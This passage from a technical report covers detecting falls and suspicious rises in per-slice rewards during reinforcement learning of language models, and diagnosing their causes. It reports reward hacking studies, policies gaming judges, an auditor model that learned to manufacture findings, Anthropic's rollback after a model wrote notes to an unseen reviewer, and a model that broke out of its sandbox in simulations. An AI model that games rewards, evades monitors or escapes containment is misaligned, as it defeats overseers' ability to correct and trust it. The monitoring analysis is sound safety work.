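The experiment's threshold of four standard deviations is also too low for a long run. If k were half a standard deviation, a CUSUM that tests for falls would raise a false alarm every 340 batches or so on average, according to Siegmund's approximations, or about six times per slice in a training run of 2,000 steps. The data were also noisy, because only about 3% of the mammograms were positive, which left roughly 34 positive cases in each batch.

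### Agents that are still learning

The experiment closest to this case is in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026). The researchers trained two agents together for 40,000 episodes and ran a detector during training on the agents' shared return, the total reward of an episode. One agent sees the colour of a goal and sends a message, and the other reads the message and moves to a landmark. At episode 20,000, the researchers changed either the colours of the landmarks or the rule that decides which landmark earns the reward.

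Their detector, KSWIN, compares the latest ten values in a window of 25 with a sample of the earlier ones. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which can range from 0 to 1. They tried it on three inputs: the raw return, its moving average over 8 episodes, and the smoothed square of the change in that average from one episode to the next, which they call Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR). Each number in the table is an average over three training runs, except the delays for raw returns, which come from the only run with an alarm after the shift.

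| What changed | Input to the detector | Alarms before the change | Delay in episodes | Runs with a detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rule | Raw return | 0 | 18,424 | 1 of 3 |
| Reward rule | Moving average | 298 | 104 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward rule | PPR | 11 | 251 | 3 of 3 |
| Landmark colours | Raw return | 0.3 | 4,178 | 1 of 3 |
| Landmark colours | Moving average | 300 | 52 | 3 of 3 |
| Landmark colours | PPR | 8 | 262 | 3 of 3 |

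The moving average's detection delays, which appear to be the shortest, are about what chance would produce. The moving average raised 300 alarms in the first 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67 episodes. The wait from a randomly chosen episode to the next alarm would have been about that long whether or not anything had changed.

The threshold helps explain both failures. With the settings used, the statistic has to exceed 0.92, so almost all of the latest ten values have to lie above, or below, almost all of the earlier ones. Noisy raw returns rarely separate that cleanly. KSWIN's threshold also assumes independent values, but neighbouring moving averages share seven of their eight episodes. They therefore move slowly, and ten in a row can easily lie on one side of the earlier values even when the distribution of returns hasn't changed.

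PPR's results are better than chance. It raised a false alarm about once every 2,000 episodes, and random alarms at that rate would have less than a 1% chance of producing three delays that averaged about 260 episodes. However, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva chose its settings partly by comparing results on the same three colour-change runs in the table. Small changes to those settings had large effects. Averaging over 10 episodes instead of 8 raised the delay from 262 episodes to 1,100, and without the final smoothing, PPR missed the change in all three runs.

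PPR would probably miss the drop in slice A. In the constructed example, an 8-step moving average would fall by 0.0125 a step for eight steps after the drop, while ordinary noise moves that average by about 0.023 a step. PPR also squares the changes, so it can't distinguish a fall from a rise, and a slow decline would hardly register.

The experiment also differs from the case here in that its agents share one reward stream with no slices, and the researchers changed the task instead of making the policy worse at it.

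Saberi Khomami and Vassileva describe an earlier method by Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri that combines a CUSUM-style test with importance sampling, which reweights old data to estimate what a different policy would have earned. Reweighting can separate changes in the environment from changes in the policy. This is of limited help in monitoring for degradation, because the correction removes the policy changes that a monitor would need to detect.

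### Finding the onset of reward hacking afterwards

Some experiments study a policy that actually gets worse during training, but search for the change after the run has ended. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for health questions. One judge scored quality, and a second added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. Because the bonus was known, they could see how much of the reward came from the feature.

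The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, which hurt its performance. With the self-praise bonus, the trained model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus. The model trained on health questions scored 36.1 on its own benchmark with the self-praise bonus and 47.4 without a bonus. The training reward kept rising in these runs, so a CUSUM that tests for a fall in reward would not have detected the damage.

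Wang and colleagues tracked the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the rewarded feature, both smoothed. They dated the onset to the first step at which both measures had passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478.

They then gave several language-model detectors the logs without the bonus or quality scores. Their own detector is an agent that can read any part of the log and run calculations on it. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, and narrows down when the exploitation began. A simpler monitor reads three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately.

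| Prompts and rewarded feature | Onset | Agent's estimate | Step-wise monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | None |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 86 | None |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | None |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent's errors add up to 120 steps, and 82 of those come from the format run. The policy adopted the format gradually in that run, and the 12 pairs of thresholds gave onsets from step 301 to step 443, so the agent's estimate of 383 is reasonable. The step-wise monitor missed three runs and was wrong by a total of 217 steps on the others. When given the scores, it still missed three runs, and its total error rose to 300 steps. General coding agents found hacking in all six runs, but their total errors ranged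 from 198 to 420 steps. The coding agent with the 198-step error used the same language model as the agent with the 120-step error, so some of the improvement seems to come from the latter's tools and search procedure.

The agent could read the whole log before naming a step, so these errors are not detection delays. It placed two onsets before the reference step, at steps 86 and 454, where a sequential alarm would have counted as false.

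In slice A, the best-fitting change point would miss the true one by about five steps on average, early or late, if it were estimated from the complete log with both reward levels known. CUSUM, given the same two levels but only the rewards up to the current step, raises its alarm about 24 steps after the drop.

The main comparison also provides no false alarm rate, because it leaves out the two settings in which no hacking occurred. A sequential version of the test would run the agent at each step on the log so far, record its first alarm, and include healthy runs. CHERRL could also be used to test statistical detectors, since at every step it records a quality score that they don't normally see.

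Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) used CUSUM in a retrospective study, *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*. They trained a small language model on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints on 67 categories of grammar. Each category contained pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the researchers measured which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. They then looked for the training step at which this preference changed. Each category is a kind of slice, but the model was learning to predict text, so there were no rewards.

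Their version of CUSUM tries every split of the checkpoints into an earlier and a later part, and picks the one with the largest difference between the two averages. A second method, from the software library ruptures, often gave a very different change point. The two change points were steps 350 and 9,750 for one category, and steps 30,000 and 8,200 for another.

A possible reason is that the formula given by Manna and colleagues compares the two averages without allowing for how many checkpoints each one contains. With 40 checkpoints, for example, splitting off the first two would give a difference more than twice as noisy as splitting them in half, so the largest difference will often come from a split near one end. The usual remedy is to divide each difference by its standard error before choosing the largest. Anyone who dates a decline from saved checkpoints should make the same correction.

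The study also found no category in which the model preferred the grammatical sentences early in training and the ungrammatical ones late in training. In 24 categories, it preferred the ungrammatical sentences both early and late. This is mild evidence against frequent reversals, at least in this one run, although a category could get worse without the model's preference reversing.

### How much does timing vary between runs?

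A relative baseline taken from earlier runs works only if healthy runs of the same recipe follow similar schedules. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) provide unusually good data on timing in *SimHack*, with 325 training runs across 33 recipes. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems whose scoring had a loophole. In most runs, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own test function and passing it. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited the loophole.

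Onset times varied with the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt, and also by chance. For each of eight recipes, the researchers repeatedly split ten runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. The error averaged 23.5% across recipes and was 44.5% for the recipe that put the prompts most prone to hacking last. A recipe with a low learning rate had no error, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold and the researchers recorded the final step as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, the average error was 27%. These errors are for medians of five runs, so a prediction for a single run would typically be further off.

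These figures are for hacking, and the timing of ordinary learning may vary less. If it varies as much, the risk of a false alarm depends on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose a slice jumped from 0.30 to 0.60 at step 200 in earlier runs, and a healthy new run makes the same jump at step 250. The new run is 0.30 below its baseline for those 50 steps, and CUSUM with k = 0.05 and h = 1.20 would raise a false alarm about five steps into the gap. The risk is lower for a gradual climb like Slice A's. If a healthy run took 25% longer to make that climb, it would be 0.06 below the baseline at step 300, just outside the tolerance, and would probably catch up without an alarm.

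A team should therefore check how much earlier runs differ in when their reward changes, as well as in how high it is, particularly for slices where the policy learns a skill suddenly. Averaging such runs makes the problem worse, because jumps at different steps average into a smooth climb that no single run follows.

The paper's simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities that the policy will solve each prompt, exploit the loophole or fail. It learns from a few runs how the results on one prompt change those probabilities on others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues simulated 100 runs of the larger model for each of the eight recipes. The predicted median onset of hacking was off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error of an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. Because the simulator works prompt by prompt, it could in principle forecast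 a range of healthy rewards for any slice, but Deng and colleagues tested it only for predicting the onset of hacking and choosing training recipes.

### The missing experiment

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) is another near miss. It presents detectors meant to run during reinforcement learning. They take their baseline from the initial phase of training, which is risky because the policy will change a great deal afterwards. One rule sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of anomaly scores from the training data. If later healthy scores had the same distribution, one in ten would exceed the threshold, and a monitor that checked every step would raise a false alarm about every ten steps.

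Testing slice detectors directly would require knowing what healthy learning would have looked like, which an ordinary run can't show. Researchers could find out by saving a checkpoint at, say, step 300 and continuing training from it in two ways, once normally and once with a fault that affects one slice. The normal continuation would show the reward level that the slice should have reached. Each version would need several repetitions, because healthy continuations also diverge by chance.

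The fault should make the policy itself worse. One way is to give the trainer wrong reference answers for some of the slice's prompts, while the monitor keeps receiving scores from a correct verifier. Another is to add training data from a domain known to interfere with the slice. Some continuations should instead contain harmless changes that a good monitor would ignore, such as harder prompts, a stricter judge or an early but healthy plateau. Frequent tests on a large set of held-out prompts would confirm which slices got worse and when.

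Every detector would process the log in order, using only past data. The researchers would set thresholds on one group of healthy runs and measure false alarms on another. They would then report how often each detector missed a fall in reward, how long it took to detect the others, and whether it identified the right slice, with separate results for thin slices and slow declines.

Measuring a detector's false alarm rate takes many runs. If a detector raises no alarm in 60 healthy runs, researchers can be about 95% confident that its chance of a false alarm per run is below 5%. This is practical with small models. The 0.6-billion-parameter runs in *SimHack* averaged about 13 GPU-hours each, so 60 of them would take about 800 GPU-hours.

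Editing existing logs would take even less work. Deng and colleagues recorded the rollouts, rewards and type of behaviour for every prompt at every step, and they plan to release the data. Most of their runs used 16 prompts a step, so a slice with half of the problems would get 8, the same as slice A. Someone could take such a slice from a stretch of training without hacking and, from a chosen step onward, change enough successes to failures to lower its mean by 0.10. Changing all the rollouts for a prompt, instead of single rollouts, would keep the results for each prompt correlated. The detectors would then be tested on real noise and a real learning curve, with a drop of known size at a known step. But an edited log can't show how a real decline develops, whether it spreads to other slices, or whether it would have reversed without intervention.

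## What should be done when a slice raises an alarm?

An alarm means that a slice's rewards have stayed below their baseline by more than chance usually explains. It doesn't identify the cause, and it may be false. The logged rewards can't show whether it is false, because they look the same either way. In the constructed example, the CUSUM statistic reaches its threshold of 1.20 in 24 steps by gaining an average of 0.05 a step, so slice A's rewards over those steps average 0.50 whether the policy got worse or the slice was unlucky. New rollouts are needed to determine which happened.

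### Changing one part at a time

A slice's mean reward depends on the policy, the prompts and the scorer. A team can test each separately if it has kept a checkpoint, prompts, outputs and a copy of the scorer from before the fall in reward. Suppose the alarm on slice A comes at step 324 and the statistic was last at zero at step 300, the estimated start of the fall. A checkpoint from step 290 leaves some margin for error in that estimate, and the scorer saved at that step can be used as the frozen judge.

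1. **Scorer test.** The current scorer marks the stored outputs from around step 290. The policy and the prompts play no part, so any change in the mean comes from the scorer. A program that checks answers should reproduce every old reward exactly. A judge model varies from call to call, so the team also needs to know how much its scores differ when nothing has changed.
2. **Prompt test.** The checkpoint from step 290 answers newly drawn prompts from the current mix, and the frozen judge marks them. If the old policy now scores 0.50 instead of 0.60, the prompts have become harder. Reusing the prompts from steps 301 to 324 would be a mistake, because a chance run of hard prompts may be what set off the alarm.
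3. **Policy test.** The current policy answers the old prompts, and the frozen judge marks both its answers and the stored ones.

With 100 prompts and 8 rollouts for each, the policy test on slice A has a standard error of about 0.017, if each prompt is equally hard for both policies. The prompt test is noisier, at about 0.037, because its prompts aren't paired. Together the two tests use 1,600 new rollouts, as many as 1.25 training steps in the constructed run.

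Held-out probe prompts are better for the policy test because the policy may have memorised answers to prompts it trained on. Rerunning the old checkpoint on its old prompts would show whether the inference system has changed.

The table gives constructed results for slice A, which normally scores 0.60 and now appears to score 0.50.

| Scorer test | Prompt test | Policy test | Cause it points to |
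|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | The policy got worse |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | The scorer became stricter |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | The prompts became harder |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.65 | The policy is still learning, but on harder prompts |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | The policy got worse, mainly on a kind of prompt that has become more common |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | A false alarm, or a dip that has already ended |

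In the fifth row, changing only the prompts lowers the reward by 0.03, and changing only the policy lowers it by 0.02. The other 0.05 of the 0.10 drop appears only when both change. One way to divide the drop is to average each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes can be made. Changing the prompts lowers the reward by 0.03 if it comes first and by 0.08 if it comes after the change of policy, so the prompts' share is 0.055. The policy's share is then 0.045. These averages are called Shapley values.

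Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, applies the same calculation within a single agent. Selvendran splits the work of question-answering search agents into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Each role is given to either the trained agent or its untrained version, and all 16 combinations are tested. Writing queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain from training. Selvendran used the method to explain gains, but a team could also apply it to a drop in a slice whose episodes have several stages.

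The scorer test is also limited, because it covers only the kinds of output that the old policy produced. If the policy starts to write its answers in a form that the scorer can't parse, the old outputs keep their scores and the policy test shows a fall, even though the answers may be as good as before. This may explain the near-zero maths score that Cai and colleagues reported after training on several domains. Reading about twenty of the new failures would usually reveal a parsing problem.

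### Which updates pushed the reward down?

If the tests suggest that the policy changed, the team still has to find what in the training caused the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for this, called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is a property of a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. Apollo Research reports testing it on several training pipelines and models.

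In separate work, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula that shows how such a measurement can work. Let s be the score of a response, and let ω be the probability of that response after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the mean score is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

where both terms are averages over responses from the policy before the update, and Δs is the change in the score that the same response receives. The covariance is negative if the update made high-scoring responses less likely. The other term is zero unless the scoring changed. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

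Suppose a policy gives short answers that score 0.80 half the time and long answers that score 0.40 the other half, for a mean of 0.60. An update halves the probability of short answers, so ω is 0.5 for short answers and 1.5 for long ones. The covariance is (0.5 × 0.80 + 1.5 × 0.40)/2 − 0.60 = −0.10. If the scorer also marks long answers 0.04 lower, the second term is 1.5 × (−0.04)/2 = −0.03. The mean falls by 0.13, with 0.10 due to the policy change and 0.03 to the scorer change.

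A slice's reward can serve as the score. At each checkpoint, the team stores rollouts on a fixed set of prompts, then computes their probability under the next checkpoint. This needs no new rollouts from the later checkpoint, and it is precise when the update is small. With 1,024 rollouts on slice A and a standard deviation of 0.2 in ω, the standard error of the covariance is about 0.003, compared with about 0.015 for the difference between two fresh samples on the same prompts. Adding up the covariances step by step shows which updates caused the damage. The team can then repeat a damaging update without one domain's prompts to test whether that domain was the cause.

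The prompts have to stay fixed, or a change in the prompt mix would also affect the covariance. Long responses are a bigger problem because their probability is a product of many small factors, so ω can vary enormously and a few responses may dominate the estimate.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on very short responses. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, included a user's hint in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The summed covariances closely matched the measured change over 100 updates, with three seeds per condition. The setup also shows how average reward can be high while reward on one slice is low. If 90% of hints are right, a policy that always follows them earns 0.90 overall and zero on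 the prompts with wrong hints.

### When the reward rises but quality doesn't

So far we have considered only falls in reward, but a policy that has learned to exploit its scorer usually produces a rise. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own, and the policy gamed both, learning either to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Comparing two investigations of the same target gave a more robust reward.

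In the constructed example, suppose slice A's proxy reward goes from 0.60 to 0.65 at step 301 while a frozen judge's score for the same rollouts goes from 0.60 to 0.55. The CUSUM for falls in the proxy reward now adds 0.60 − 0.65 − 0.05 = −0.10 a step on average, so it stays near zero. A CUSUM on the frozen judge's score would take about 108 steps to detect a fall this small. Monitoring the gap between the two scores is much faster:

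S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (x_t − y_t) − G₀ − k)

Here x_t is the proxy reward, y_t is the frozen judge's score and G₀ is the normal gap. The gap widens by 0.10, twice the fall in y. The gap is also less noisy than either score, because hard prompts lower both. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.13 and their correlation is 0.8, the gap's standard deviation is about 0.08. A threshold of about 0.51 then gives an ARL of 10,000 steps, and the alarm comes after about 11 steps.

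The gap also needs a relative baseline. If the frozen judge's score normally rises by 0.8 for every 1.0 of proxy reward, a healthy rise in slice A's proxy reward from 0.30 to 0.60 widens the gap by 0.06, which exceeds the tolerance. A monitor can estimate this relation on a stretch of training whose outputs someone has read, then track how far the frozen judge's score falls below the prediction. The scorer test should still come first after an alarm, since a proxy scorer that has become more lenient widens the gap without any change in the policy. The gap can't replace the detector for falls, because it stays the same when both scores fall by the same amount.

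What the gap can reveal depends on which errors the scorers share. Write the two scores as

x = q + a + b and y = q + b

where q is the quality that people want, b is the error that both scorers make, and a is the error that only the proxy makes. The gap is a, so b drops out entirely. If the policy learns something that raises b by 0.10 and lowers q by 0.10, neither score moves and neither does the gap. The invented refusals that Liu and colleagues found were worse still for a monitor, because both judges' scores went up. Two judges built from similar language models probably share many such errors. A program that checks facts or a person who reads a random sample is more likely to make different ones.

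A frozen judge can also lose its independence if a team repeatedly uses its scores to choose checkpoints or rewards. The team will tend to select policies that the judge scores too highly, even though no gradient came from those scores.

### Choosing a response and restarting the detector

The right response depends on the cause. Giving slice A more prompts makes sense if the policy has forgotten something and the scorer is sound, but if the policy is exploiting the scorer, extra prompts teach it the exploit faster.

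| Response | When it fits | Main cost or risk | Restarting the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch longer | The fall is small, or may be temporary | More steps on a worse policy | Set the statistic to zero and keep the baseline |
| Sample more | The cause is unclear | Extra rollouts | Use a threshold that matches the lower noise |
| Give the slice more prompts | The policy has forgotten, and the scorer is sound | Less training for other slices, memorisation | Set the statistic to zero and recheck baselines that use other slices |
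| Pause training | More steps could do serious damage | Idle machines | Keep the statistic if nothing has changed |
| Return to a checkpoint | The damage is serious and lasting | Lost progress, and the fall may recur | Restore the statistic and baseline saved with the checkpoint |

Watching longer can help show whether an alarm was real, provided the detector restarts from zero and uses only new rewards. On slice A, the restarted detector raises a second alarm within 45 steps about 95% of the time if the drop is real and lasting, and about 0.5% of the time if the first alarm was false. But the extra rollouts for the policy test would give an answer within a couple of steps, so watching is mainly useful for learning whether a confirmed drop lasts.

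A common mistake would be to set a new baseline from the rewards that triggered the alarm. After a false alarm, those rewards average about 0.50 although the slice's true level is still 0.60, and a detector with a baseline of 0.50 would miss a real drop to that level. If the scorer or the prompts have changed, the team can immediately use a better baseline from the diagnostic tests. For a new scorer, this is the old outputs' mean under that scorer, and for new prompts, it is the old checkpoint's mean on those prompts. Each mean shows what the earlier policy would score under the new conditions.

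If the batch size stays fixed, doubling slice A's share of prompts from 5% to 10% takes away about 5% of the other slices' prompts. That loss is worth accepting if slice A recovers as quickly as the maths scores did in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. Side effects can still appear in areas that nobody measures. Anthropic acknowledges this about an experiment in which its model Claude devised fixes for alignment failures. The researchers rejected a fix only if it damaged a limited set of capabilities chosen beforehand, so the fixes they accepted may have damaged others.

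Returning to a checkpoint loses the most work, and it achieves little unless the team also changes what caused the fall. The checkpoint should be from well before the estimated start of the fall, especially if the decline was gradual. The discarded steps also have to be removed from the monitor's history for every slice. Suppose the run containing slice A goes back from step 324 to step 290, and another slice had jumped from 0.40 to 0.60 between those steps. 0.40 is now normal for that slice again, but a baseline that keeps the slice's best level would stay at 0.60 and cause a false alarm within a few steps.

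### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a rare public account of such decisions at a large developer. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It had apparently learned to do this in environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The team resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

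Anthropic describes classifiers, automated reviews of environments before and during training, and people who decide what to do about each flag, but it doesn't say that a sequential test played any part. A detector for falls in reward would probably not have helped. A detector for the habit itself could have been fast, provided someone had thought of the habit beforehand. If notes to an unmentioned reviewer went from 0.1% of rollouts to 1%, a CUSUM on their frequency would need about 1,200 independent rollouts to detect the change at an ARL of 10,000 steps, which is less than one step of the constructed run.

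By spring, the company was producing environments faster than its reviewers could vet them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April it froze all changes to its production environments, though not training itself, for about a month while it rebuilt the review process and the underlying software. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs.

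Leaving a flawed environment in the mix may do damage well outside its own slice. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to succeed at a task. Before that training, the model didn't misbehave to the same degree. Training on 80 such environments together is likely to have a much stronger effect than training on one among hundreds of sound ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a single missed alarm would do. It does suggest that delay can do more harm than the loss of reward on the slice. In a later account of its security incidents, Anthropic says that its audits before release hadn't warned of misalignment that severe.

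During training, reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise. Using another model to review flags would require the same care about false alarms. Rosu and Wang found that they had to train their auditor on some targets with no planted behaviour to keep it from flagging healthy models.

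When a reviewer dismisses an alarm from a sequential detector, they can record which test supported the decision and restart the detector at zero with its baseline unchanged. If the drop is real and lasting, the detector soon raises another alarm, so a mistaken dismissal can be corrected.
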